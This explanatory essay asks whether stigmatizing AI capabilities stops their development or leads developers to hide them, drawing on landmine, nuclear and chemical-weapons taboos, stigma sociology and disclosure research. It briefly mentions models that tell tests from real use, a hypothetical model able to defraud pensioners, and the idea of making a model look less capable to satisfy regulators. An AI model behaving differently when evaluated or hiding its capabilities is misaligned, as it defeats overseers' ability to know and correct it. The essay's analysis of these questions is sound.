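# Does Stigmatizing an AI Capability Stop Its Development or Make Developers Hide It?

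## The question and the terms it needs

People condemn some things that AI systems can do or might be built to do, such as killing without a human decision, deceiving users or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Campaigners, governments and some AI companies encourage this condemnation, hoping that no developer will want to be known for building such a system. But a developer can also protect its reputation by keeping quiet about the capability. People have long asked whether disapproval leads mostly to restraint or mostly to silence in weapons, air safety and medicine, and they now ask the same about AI.

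A company trains a new model for customer service and office work. In simulated phone calls, its testers find that the model can win the trust of a lonely pensioner and talk them out of their savings. Nobody at the company wanted this. The company can try to drop the ability, by retraining the model or abandoning it. It can also publish the finding, say nothing and sell the model anyway, or make sure that next year's model never takes that test.

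A capability is something an AI system is able to do, such as swindle pensioners, whether or not anyone wants it to. If the system actually swindles someone, in a test or in use, that is a behaviour. A developer is any company or state body that builds AI systems.

If the news came out, the company might suffer stigma, meaning disapproval that attaches to an actor because it has, makes or does a certain thing, and that lowers its standing. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applies the sociology of stigma to states and adopts a definition by the sociologists Link and Phelan. People label a difference, tie the label to a stereotype, separate "them" from "us", and then strip the labelled party of status and treat it worse. Stigma requires this loss of status. Her example of a label that may not cause it is the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries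 by how corrupt they seem. A bad headline about the company would also be only a label. Stigma would start when engineers turned down its job offers and clients stopped mentioning that they use its products. Adler-Nissen adds that a spoiled identity can outlast the conduct that spoiled it, so dropping the capability after the news is out may not restore the company's reputation.

A taboo is a prohibition so strong that people treat even considering the act as wrong. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments on such reactions. People responded with moral outrage to proposals that put a price on sacred values, and Christian fundamentalists tried to cleanse themselves morally after just thinking about heretical what-if questions about the Bible. The paper's theory also predicts more anger at a decision maker who spent longer weighing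 a forbidden trade, even one who refused it. The experiments tested how individuals judge individuals, so applying the findings to companies is a guess. The worry for AI is that a taboo could make testing seem wrong too, because testing whether a model can swindle pensioners requires someone at the company to ask it to.

Disclosure means telling a regulator, an outside reviewer or the public what the developer has built or found, or what has gone wrong. Concealment means keeping something the developer knows from outsiders who would want to know it. The company conceals if it sells the model and says nothing. Avoided testing means not looking for a capability or behaviour because a record of finding it would hurt the developer. If the company cancels next year's test for this reason, it can truthfully say that it knows of no problem. Open defiance means developing or using the stigmatized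 thing in public and accepting the disapproval. For example, the company might advertise its model as the most persuasive AI on the market. Adler-Nissen uses Cuba as her example of a defiant state, and she describes how some states wear their stigma as a badge of honour.

Avoided testing is the hardest of these to see from outside. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) present an economic model in which firms choose whether to investigate the dangers of their own products. For any given level of knowledge, consumers are better off when firms must disclose what they know. But firms learn more when they are allowed to stay silent about bad news, so a disclosure rule can leave everyone knowing less. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI. A model that credibly reported morally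 significant inner states could be a legal and public-relations liability, so some developers have reason not to improve the methods that would make such reports credible. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues more generally that commercial incentives may keep AI companies from researching or publicizing findings that hurt their products. These arguments describe incentives, not how often developers act on them.

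### What a taboo can forbid

A taboo can apply to building a thing, possessing it, using it or admitting to it. Several times in history, some of these taboos have existed without the others, though people often conflate them.

The best-known weapons taboo, the nuclear taboo, covers use but not possession. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, describes taboos as concerning things "not done, not said, or not touched", and defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. She notes that it does not entirely forbid acquiring them or openly preparing to use them. Five states declare their arsenals, and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty lets them keep those arsenals for now.

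Governments dealt with the use and possession of germ weapons in separate treaties. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only their use. The 1972 convention then banned developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining them, but did not expressly forbid using them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports that the convention's parties have filled this gap at review conferences by reasoning that "use presupposes possession".

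Israel's nuclear weapons are an example of a capability that is taboo to admit. *Israel's NC3 Profile* (Cohen 2019) describes a secret bargain of 1969 in which the United States agreed to tolerate the weapons as long as they stayed "undeclared and untested". Israel has never acknowledged them. On the website of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, the historian Cohen writes that this policy "combines secrecy, ambiguity and taboo", and that the United States supports it by declassifying almost nothing that would confirm American knowledge of the weapons. The arrangement restrained Israel from testing openly but did not stop the programme.

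The incentives of the company with the swindling model depend heavily on which of these the public objects to. If people object only to use, the company can keep the model, block the behaviour and talk about it freely. If they object to the company having the model at all, blocking the behaviour doesn't help its reputation, and it has more reason to stay silent. If the published finding causes outrage while rivals that never ran the test escape criticism, the taboo is in effect on admission, whatever the campaigners intended.

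### Why a capability is unlike a weapon

A developer may end up with an AI capability it never decided to build, unlike a state that owns landmines, which chose to make or buy them. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is very good at breaking into software. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it for that, and the skill arose from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most concerned to see the model, in the company's own tests, turn software flaws into working pieces of an attack and then join them into a complete one.

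A developer therefore depends on testing to know what its system can do, and testing is incomplete. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that developers and others often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use. A test can prove that a capability exists, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is absent, so *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats test results as an estimate of the lower bound of what a system can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies were uncertain about what their models could do, rather than hiding a known capability.

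Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. This report is about concealment by developers, which is a separate problem.

Getting rid of a capability is also harder than scrapping a stockpile. The skills needed to defraud a pensioner, such as patience and tact, are much the same as those needed to calm an angry customer. A developer can instead keep the capability and block the behaviour. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that stop it from performing high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable 5 should be an improvement for critics who object to the behaviour, but not for those who object to anyone having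 the capability.

The contrast with weapons has limits. Connecting a model to a missile launcher is a deliberate decision, and disapproval of it can influence a defence ministry much as disapproval of landmines influences a munitions maker. But when a capability is unplanned, "don't build it" gives a developer little guidance, because the developer finds out what it has built only afterwards.

### What a falling count can mean

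Suppose that developers reported 100 cases of models deceiving users last year and 40 this year, after a loud campaign against deceptive AI. Either the cases fell or the share that developers reported did, and nobody can tell which from the count alone. Avoided testing makes matters worse, because a developer can report only what it has found. The number of reports is the number of real cases, times the share that developers find, times the share of those that they report. Quite different histories give the same 40:

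| | Real cases | Share found | Share of found cases reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 250 | 80% | 50% | 100 |
| This year, if deception fell | 100 | 80% | 50% | 40 |
| This year, if developers concealed more | 250 | 80% | 20% | 40 |
| This year, if developers tested less | 250 | 32% | 50% | 40 |
| This year, if deception doubled and developers both tested less and concealed more | 500 | 40% | 20% | 40 |

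In the last row, the campaigners see a 60 per cent drop although the problem has doubled. People who run reporting schemes know that reports can mislead in this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cautions that the voluntary reports in its incident database cover only some of what happens, and that users should not generally rely on them to identify trends.

To tell the possibilities apart, an observer needs evidence that does not depend on the developer choosing to disclose it, such as physical traces. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder. For AI, the nearest equivalents to the recorder are stored logs and the model itself, which an outsider with access can test again months later.

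Outside inspection is another. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when explicitly directed to and given network access, so outsiders did not have to rely on Anthropic's own account. However, the reliability of an inspection depends on how much access the inspectors have. The National Security Archive records that American inspectors twice cleared Israel's Dimona nuclear site in the 1960s, after tours that the Israelis had deliberately cut short.

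People who took part in secret programmes sometimes talk about them years later. In a 1981 book, the founding director of Israel's weapons development authority hinted at what his teams had assembled in May 1967. In 1999, a retired general told Cohen about a contingency plan from the same weeks to set off a nuclear device in the Sinai, but Cohen could not determine how serious the plan had been because the general's account wavered. A more serious problem is that if nobody ever discloses a secret programme, the record looks the same as if the programme had never existed.

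The clearest evidence comes from cases where the rules on punishment change while the underlying activity stays steady. Suppose an airline stops disciplining pilots for errors they report, starting on 1 January, and reports rise from 40 in December to 100 in January, with the same crews flying the same routes. Pilots would not have become that much more careless in a month, so most of the increase must be errors they used to keep to themselves. The method works best over short periods, because the new rule may eventually change how carefully people fly. It is harder to apply to AI, where the underlying activity rarely stays steady. Anthropic's previous leading model was two months old when Mythos Preview outperformed it.

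### Other reasons to keep quiet

Proof that a developer concealed something would not show that stigma was the reason, because companies routinely keep secrets from competitors. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, notes that developers often keep key information proprietary. There can also be a safety argument for secrecy. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that the results of dangerous-capability tests tend to track a model's overall strength, so a rival that reads them may learn that it is behind and cut corners on safety to catch up.

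The danger of misuse is another reason for silence. Instructions for drawing a dangerous capability out of one model may work on another, and publishing them helps people who would misuse them. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave misuse as its reason for restricting Mythos Preview. States also keep capabilities secret for military security, often with other motives as well. Cohen writes that Prime Minister Ben Gurion kept nearly all of the cabinet out of Israel's nuclear project for secrecy, speed and political deniability. Regulation can produce silence even without moral disapproval. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, mentions that a developer may gain by making its model look less capable than it is, because the model then satisfies the regulator more easily.

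These motives lead to somewhat different patterns of secrecy. A developer worried about misuse would probably withhold methods and access but be willing to say that the capability exists, and Anthropic did publish 244 pages on a model that it would not sell to the general public. A developer protecting a commercial lead would probably become less secretive once rivals had caught up. A developer that fears stigma has reason to hide that the capability exists, even when disclosing it would help no attacker or competitor. These differences are hard to detect, and a company can always cite security when its real concern is embarrassment. Letting someone else see the withheld material is a partial check. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that reviewers inside and outside the company will be asked whether its redactions are appropriate.

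Setting these other motives aside, there are three views of what stigma does. The first is that it keeps developers from building the condemned capability, because few want to lose reputation, staff and customers over it. The second is that it mainly leads developers to stop discussing and testing the capability, while they still build it and outsiders know less about it. The third is that either can happen, depending on how likely outsiders are to find out and whether developers are penalized for having the capability or for admitting to it, since these factors determine what developers stand to lose from each choice.

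## The case that stigma holds development back

People who think stigma restrains developers rely mostly on the history of weapons. In their account, disapproval brings penalties for owning a weapon, and over time it also changes what officials want. An army that once treated the weapon as ordinary equipment comes to think that a respectable country doesn't have it. If so, concealment should decline as fewer people want the weapon.

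### How campaigners create a stigma

The political scientist Richard Price described the process in 1998, a few months after more than 120 governments signed a treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. Armies had laid mines for decades, but few civilians in rich countries thought much about them, so campaigners first had to make mines an issue. In the early 1990s, surgeons and aid workers in Cambodia, Afghanistan and elsewhere began publishing firsthand accounts of farmers and children losing limbs, often long after the fighting had stopped.

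Six organizations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and within five years it had about a thousand member groups. These groups shared evidence, lobbied their own governments and found allies in a few foreign ministries, above all Canada's.

Price called the next step grafting. The campaigners linked their case against mines to rules that governments already accepted, such as those requiring soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and prohibiting weapons that cause needless suffering. They also compared mines to poison gas. The comparison was easy to make because a mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. An official who supported the ban on gas now needed a reason to oppose one on mines.

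This shifted the burden of proof from campaigners, who had been expected to show that mines did more harm than good, to defence ministries, which now had to show in public that they needed them. Many struggled to do so. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study of past wars that found no case in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome, and dozens of military officers endorsed it. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, but the other negotiators refused.

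Price explains how governments came to accept a rule against mines. But mines are cheap, simple and rarely decisive, so many armies could give them up without losing much. Nuclear weapons are a harder case because the governments that had them based their defence on them.

Tannenwald starts her history in 1945, when the atomic bomb carried no particular stigma and about 86 per cent of Americans surveyed approved of the bombings of Japan. She finds that the taboo on using nuclear weapons then grew in four ways. The first was public pressure, especially after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, as people learned that radioactive fallout was getting into milk. The second was rivalry between states, as the Soviet Union kept proposing a ban on use, partly to discredit American weapons, while building its own. The third was the actions of individual leaders, such as President Truman, who refused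 to give the military custody of the bombs. Finally, each crisis that passed without a nuclear attack made a future attack seem more of a break with custom.

Her best evidence is that the American government tried to end the taboo and failed. Secretary of State Dulles told the National Security Council in October 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". The Eisenhower administration wrote small nuclear weapons into its war plans as if they were ordinary munitions, and Dulles spent years telling the public that they were. By the end of the decade, he and Eisenhower had conceded that the public did not believe this. In 1958 Eisenhower remarked that the new thermonuclear weapons were less powerful than world opinion. They made several of these remarks in private, where they had little reason to feign respect for a norm they disliked.

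This history is mixed evidence, though, that stigma holds development back. The United States built an immense arsenal in the same years. Testing is part of development, and public pressure helped to produce a pause in testing in 1958 and a ban on atmospheric tests in 1963, but the weapons programmes continued. The early stigma also led to some concealment, even as officials became more reluctant to use the weapon. After Hiroshima, the US War Department played down evidence of radiation sickness, apparently because officials feared that people would compare the bomb to poison gas. Tannenwald adds that in the 1950s the government deliberately withheld information about the hazards of radiation and testing.

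### States that never joined, and what their denials prove

The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the mine ban. Another political scientist, Adam Bower, argues that such a treaty can still bind outsiders socially, though not legally. Its members meet every year, publish reports and vote on resolutions, which establishes a standard that journalists, allies and campaigners apply to everyone. Countries outside the treaty then have to explain why they fall short. They may also have practical reasons to comply. For example, an army that fights alongside treaty members can't get their help laying mines, because the treaty forbids them to assist. The absence of the great powers also lets the remaining governments write a stricter rule.

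On this view, a state outside the treaty might stop exporting mines, use fewer of them, or describe its policy as a step towards the treaty's goals. It might also lay mines and deny it. Bower and Price count the denial as evidence that the norm exists, since a state has no need to hide conduct that is considered acceptable. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in Nicaragua v. United States (1986), holding that a state which breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to exceptions within the rule confirms the rule.

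This argument can seem impossible to disprove, because on its terms the norm works whether a state openly gives up its mines or secretly lays them.

Open violation without apology could count against the claim that stigma restrains governments, if nobody penalized the violator. Denials that began before the campaign against a weapon could also count against it, because they may have a military motive. Armies, for example, have always kept minefields secret so that the enemy walks into them. The audience for a denial can help distinguish the two motives. A government worried about stigma should deny most firmly to those who disapprove and speak more freely to those who don't, whereas one that is hiding a minefield from the enemy should tell neither. If private records show officials discussing a weapon for years without worrying about their country's reputation, their public denials probably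 had another cause.

A single denial is weaker evidence of a norm the more often states would deny the act anyway. Suppose that an accused government denies laying mines 90 per cent of the time if it feels bound by a norm, and 60 per cent of the time, for ordinary military reasons, if it doesn't. An observer who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the norm existed should raise that to only 60 per cent after one denial.

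A denial can show that a government expects disapproval without showing that the disapproval changed what it built. Those who believe stigma restrains development can partly answer that a state with a secret weapon can't export it openly, parade it or easily test it, as Israel found with its nuclear weapons. These limits probably make some programmes smaller or slower. But a denial alone is just as consistent with a programme running at full speed.

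### When exposure weakens the rule

Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that exposing violators can weaken a prohibition in two ways, although most people who favour a prohibition assume that exposure strengthens it. Under the pessimism mechanism, a state learns that others are breaking the rule and concludes that breaking it would harm its reputation less than it had thought. Under the threat mechanism, a state learns that a neighbour or enemy has the weapon and wants one for protection.

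The model is a game between three states, A, B and an enforcer, E. A first decides whether to break the rule. E sees what A did, but B doesn't. If A has broken the rule, E learns how hard it can punish A, then chooses whether to expose the violation or hide it. If E exposes it, A can give in and be forgiven, or carry on and be punished. Finally, B decides whether to break the rule itself.

Some invented numbers show how B reasons. Suppose B gains 3 points for each of the two states that obeys, 2 points from having the weapon, and another 2 if it has the weapon when A does too, because it can then defend itself. B's totals are:

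| | B obeys | B gets the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A obeys | 6 | 5 |
| A has the weapon | 3 | 4 |

B obeys if it knows that A obeys, and arms if it knows that A has armed. If B is unsure, it obeys as long as it thinks the chance that A has secretly armed is below one half.

Suppose E gains 10 points for each state that obeys and loses 1 for hiding a violation. If exposure would make A give up the weapon, E gets 20 points by exposing A and only 9 by hiding the violation. But if A would keep the weapon regardless, E gets nothing by exposing A, because B then arms too, and still gets 9 by hiding the violation. So an enforcer that sincerely wants the rule to survive will hide the violations it can't reverse, provided that B will obey if it doesn't know about them.

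B can work this out too, so E's silence doesn't fully reassure it. Suppose B sees a 30 per cent chance that A wanted the weapon enough to break the rule, and a 50 per cent chance that E would be too weak to stop it. If B hears nothing, either A obeyed (70 per cent) or A armed and E hid it (15 per cent). B therefore puts the chance of a hidden weapon at 15 in 85, or about 18 per cent, and obeys. If B instead puts the two chances at 70 and 80 per cent, its estimate rises to about 65 per cent, and it arms even if A has done nothing. Carnegie and Carson describe this as a way hiding violations can erode a rule over time.

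The formal game captures only the threat mechanism. Carnegie and Carson assume, for simplicity, that a state's willingness to comply doesn't depend on how many others comply, while pessimism is the claim that it does. They support pessimism with other evidence, including declassified American documents and studies of tax compliance and juvenile gangs.

The documents concern 13 secret nuclear programmes. Carnegie and Carson find that the United States concealed what it knew about five of them: Israel's, India's, Pakistan's, South Africa's and, before 1990, Iraq's. In each case American officials thought the programme was unlikely to stop and that other countries might copy it. Henry Kissinger wrote of Israel's weapons in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials worried about Egypt and Syria, which Israel's bomb threatened directly, and also about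 distant countries such as Japan and Sweden, which might conclude that the new norm was weak.

The United States publicised other countries' nuclear programmes when it thought that pressure would work. In 1975 it discovered that South Korea was seeking a bomb. It leaked the story to newspapers, consulted the countries that might supply nuclear equipment and threatened to cut military aid, and South Korea suspended its programme in 1976. The United States did not expect Brazil to stop its programme, but exposed it anyway because it saw little risk that other countries would respond by building their own bombs.

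Another possible explanation is that Washington was protecting its friends. Carnegie and Carson reply that Iraq and India were not allies, although they accept that friendship may have played some part in cases such as Pakistan. The documents show that officials believed concealment would keep other countries in line, but they can't establish whether it did. Egypt's president warned publicly of an Israeli bomb in 1960, and a newspaper reported Israel's arsenal in 1970, so other governments may have held back for different reasons.

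If the argument is right, a stigma may depend on some concealment. People obey partly because they think nearly everyone else does, and they may think so only because violators hide. This supports the view that stigma restrains development, since hiding a violation keeps it from encouraging others. But it also makes the restraint fragile, because a few leaks could quickly weaken a norm that has survived through ignorance. Campaigners who demand full disclosure might cause the same damage.

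For AI, the enforcer could be a government institute that tests models before release. Suppose the institute finds that a company has deliberately trained a model to manipulate voters, but has no power to stop it. If the institute publishes the finding, rivals may decide that everyone is doing it, or that they will lose business unless they do it too. If it stays quiet, rivals may hold back, but voters get no warning. Secrecy may be tolerable for a nuclear weapon, which harms nobody directly while it stays in its bunker, but a manipulative model does harm in ordinary use, whether or not anyone copies it.

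### The same argument about AI

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that a moral backlash could greatly reduce the chance of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by 2043. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and violent attacks using AI to set off the backlash. His main point was that forecasters assume talent and money will keep flowing into AI, when both depend on the field being respectable.

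Miller thinks recruitment would suffer first, because AI researchers are used to prestige rather than hatred and could easily move to well-paid work in gaming or cybersecurity. Investors who already avoid tobacco and gambling would avoid AI too, and a large company that owned an AI laboratory might sell it to protect its share price. Then suppliers would withdraw, including banks, law firms and landlords. Restrictive laws would become easier to pass, as Miller believes happened with human cloning once the public found it repugnant. In response to the worry about secrecy, he argues that if most people thought AGI research was evil, developers' own friends and colleagues would report them.

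The stigma Miller describes attaches to a whole profession, unlike the stigma against mines. A munitions firm could stop making mines and recover its reputation. But if all AI work were disreputable, the company with the swindling model from the previous section would gain little by removing that one ability. Miller also notes that researchers in stigmatized fields become self-selected for thick skins. By the same logic, the people who stayed in AI would be those least sensitive to disapproval, and the colleagues most likely to report a secret project might already have left.

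Since 2025, campaigners have tried more specific prohibitions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations that September, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. It began with more than 200 prominent supporters and now has over 300, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. More than 90 organizations have also signed. Some signatories work for AI developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organization.

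Much of the call follows Price's steps. The organizers graft their proposals onto existing commitments, noting, for instance, that the United States and China already agree that AI should not control the launch of nuclear weapons. Their supporters include Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. But the organizers endorse no specific red line and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Most of their examples forbid using, deploying or releasing a system, such as one that passes itself off as human, so a developer could comply while openly keeping many of the underlying capabilities.

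The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all mental tasks. Development would remain prohibited until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the first supporters ranged from the AI pioneer Hinton to the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The total had reached 71,390 by July 2026.

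The institute's stated aim is to create common knowledge of this opposition, meaning that people know about it and know that others know. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is worth doing even without a concrete policy. It is the pessimism mechanism in reverse. Someone who privately dislikes the race to superintelligence may stay quiet because they think they are alone, and a long and varied list of names shows them that they aren't.

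Bower and Price's reasoning about denial gives a rough measure of how far the stigma has developed. If nobody hides what is acceptable, then people who announce something freely don't expect to suffer for it. The institute notes that many leading AI companies openly say they want to build superintelligence. Unease about that goal may be widespread, but it has not become a taboo strong enough to make companies deny it.

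AI may be too useful to stigmatize, as a reader objected to Miller in 2023. Almost any business can profit from a model that understands text a little better, and the computing power behind it has many other uses. Human cloning, perhaps the closest example of a technology that moral disapproval stopped, promised only distant and uncertain gains.

Miller replied that the great benefits of AGI are speculative, although he accepts that the case for narrower AI tools is stronger. He added that intelligence research, behaviour genetics and his own field of evolutionary psychology also promised society large benefits before moral condemnation crushed them. In his view, once stigma convinces people that a field is evil, they stop believing in its promised benefits.

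That is plausible for benefits nobody has seen yet, but less so for a tool that people use every day at work. The fields Miller names also depended on universities and grants, support that a hostile committee can cut off, whereas AI companies have paying customers. Those fields still survived, with fewer and tougher researchers, as Miller's own career shows.

The institute tries to avoid the problem by separating superintelligence from useful AI. Its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, presents AI tools as a way to help people flourish and solve the world's most pressing problems. People could then condemn superintelligence while still using AI tools, much as they accept nuclear power stations but reject nuclear war. The distinction may be hard to maintain, because dangerous abilities can arise from the same general training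 that makes a model useful. A company could come close to superintelligence by improving its office software, without starting a project that its staff would be ashamed to join.

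## The case that stigma mainly produces silence

People who think stigma mainly produces silence argue that it hurts developers only when outsiders find out about the capability. A developer can therefore avoid the harm by hiding the capability, which is often easier than giving it up.

### Marks that others can't see

The sociologist Goffman (1963), in *Stigma*, divided stigmatized people into the discredited and the discreditable. A discredited person assumes that others can see the mark or already know about it, as with a facial scar. A discreditable person has a mark that others don't know about and can't see at once, such as a past stay in a mental hospital. The discredited person has to get through awkward encounters, while the discreditable person has to control information by deciding whom to tell, when and how, and whether to lie. If a former patient's neighbours despise mental patients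 but treat him well because they don't know about his past, he has a lot to lose by telling them.

A developer with a hidden AI capability is discreditable in the same way. People who use its customer-service model to change a delivery date can't tell that the model could also talk a pensioner out of their savings. The company stays respectable as long as it says nothing, and it doesn't need a secret laboratory to hide the capability. A state that lays landmines has a harder time hiding it, because the mines eventually injure people, and surgeons and journalists can count the injured.

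Goffman also stressed that no attribute is shameful in itself. He quoted a professional criminal who used to look over his shoulder before entering a public library, in case someone he knew saw him. An AI model's skill at breaking into software could similarly appeal to a security firm but embarrass a company that makes homework helpers. A developer with both kinds of customer might advertise the skill to the first and hide it from the second.

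The case that stigma restrains developers depends partly on officials coming to share the disapproval. But Goffman thought that stigmatized people usually share it already, and that this is why they feel ashamed. A developer may sincerely believe that AI shouldn't manipulate lonely people, discover that its model can, and have no reliable way to remove the ability. Staff who believe this more strongly will be more embarrassed by the discovery.

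A damaged reputation can last after the problem is fixed, so the company also has a reason to fix its model quietly. Other developers then won't learn that their own models may have the same problem.

### What states do once others know

Adler-Nissen studied states that others had already condemned and identified three ways they respond. In one, stigma recognition, a state accepts the judgement and works to become acceptable again. Her example is West Germany, which sought the approval of the countries that had defeated it and joined their institutions. From the 1980s, it also made the Nazi past a serious political issue at home. By 2007 Germany's standing had changed so much that when Poland's prime minister brought up the Nazis' killing of Poles to argue for more votes in the European Union, other governments criticized Poland.

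In stigma rejection, a state agrees that the condemned thing is bad but denies that the label fits. When the far-right Freedom Party entered Austria's government in February 2000, the other 14 members of the European Union froze bilateral relations with Austria. Leaders at a summit in Portugal skipped the group photograph because several of them didn't want to stand next to the Austrian chancellor. The Austrian government insisted that it shared Europe's values. Smaller countries worried about interference in their own politics, and a committee of three reported that the sanctions had offended Austrian voters and strengthened the party. The 14 lifted them that September, with the party still in office.

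Adler-Nissen calls open defiance like Cuba's "counter-stigmatization." The United States imposed an embargo on Cuba in 1960, and in the 1990s it tried to penalize foreign companies that traded there. Canada, Mexico and the European Union responded by forbidding their own citizens to comply. In 2009 the UN General Assembly condemned the embargo by 187 votes to 3, which left the United States more isolated on the issue than Cuba.

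Only Germany gave its critics what they wanted. It had lost a war and was occupied, so it could not hide what it had done. Adler-Nissen compares rejection to what Goffman called passing, in which someone with a hidden mark behaves as if they had none. Austria had done this for decades by presenting itself as Hitler's first victim. The public learned only in 1986 that Kurt Waldheim, a former UN Secretary-General, had enrolled in a Nazi paramilitary organization in 1938.

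These states were already discredited, so their behaviour is a better guide to what a developer might do after a leak than to whether it would hide something beforehand. But what a developer expects to happen after a leak affects whether it chooses to hide. Adler-Nissen finds that states tend to accept a stigma when they share the norm behind it and respect their critics' moral authority. Weak states may have little choice, while very powerful ones may feel able to ignore the criticism. An AI company with loyal customers and a friendly government is closer to the powerful states. It might reasonably expect to survive exposure as Austria did, whereas Germany's kind of honesty took decades to bring benefits.

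Research on norms may understate how often actors hide. *Revealing the hidden* (2026) notes that scholars have concentrated on observable disputes over norms, and it instead examines hidden disputes that unauthorized disclosures exposed.

### What people hide in surveys and at work

Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, tried to measure how many Americans privately support using chemical weapons but won't say so. They used a list experiment, a survey method that lets people admit an embarrassing view without anyone knowing they hold it.

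In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group reads a short list of ordinary statements, and each person reports how many they agree with but not which ones. The other group does the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the use of chemical weapons. Supporters can count that statement without revealing their view, because the interviewer sees only a total. The groups should agree equally often with the ordinary statements, so any difference between their averages comes from the extra one. If the first group agrees with 2.00 statements on average and the second with 2.25, about 25 per cent of people support using the weapons. If only 10 per cent say so when asked directly, another 15 per cent are hiding their support.

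These averages are invented, but the percentages match what the political scientists found. Their three experiments put the hidden share at 10 to 17 per cent. In their summary, republished by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), they say that about 15 per cent of Americans hide their support and about 10 per cent state it openly. In an ordinary poll, about nine in ten Americans would therefore appear not to support chemical warfare, when the real share is about three in four.

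The method has weaknesses. A person who agrees with every statement on the list reveals that they agree with the sensitive one, and some people may count carelessly. The result is an estimate for the whole group, so it can't show that any particular person was insincere.

Most of the opposition to chemical weapons was sincere, which gives some support to the idea that taboos change what people want. But hidden supporters can still affect policy by voting in secret for a president who shares their view. Blair, Chu and Schwartz warn that a shock like the attacks of 11 September 2001 could weaken the opposition further. Opposition could weaken in the same way inside an AI company if some managers condemn manipulative models only because their colleagues do, and a rival starts making a lot of money from one. This is only an analogy, because the surveys asked the public about using a weapon, not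 building one.

The three political scientists still prefer insincere opposition to none. Germany openly admitted using poison gas in the First World War and argued that it was more humane than other weapons. Syria's president Assad authorized chemical attacks while saying in interviews that such weapons were morally unacceptable. The political scientists take Assad's pretence as a sign that the norm is stronger now, as Bower and Price do with denials about landmines, but the stronger norm did not protect the Syrians whom Assad's forces gassed.

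People also hide much milder things, possibly including their use of AI at work. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that he or she used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 per cent.

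Schilke and Reimann tried gentler disclosures, such as saying that a person had reviewed the AI's work, but trust still fell. It fell even among people who often used AI. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), which reviews this research, Schilke and Reimann think disclosure makes a person's work seem less legitimate.

Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, an essay by the two researchers which the University of Arizona published, describes the dilemma this creates. A person can disclose and risk a backlash, or stay silent and risk a worse one later. Silence is tempting for anyone who doubts that others will find out. But the experiments measured how people reacted to disclosure, not how many AI users keep quiet as a result.

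Other experiments have given less consistent results. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) had 40 people read news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed disclosure, although both kinds made readers check sources more often. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* also mentions a study of advertising in which disclosure had both positive and negative effects. If Prajod's result holds in larger samples, developers would have a reason to publish a vague sentence about a model's risks and leave out the details.

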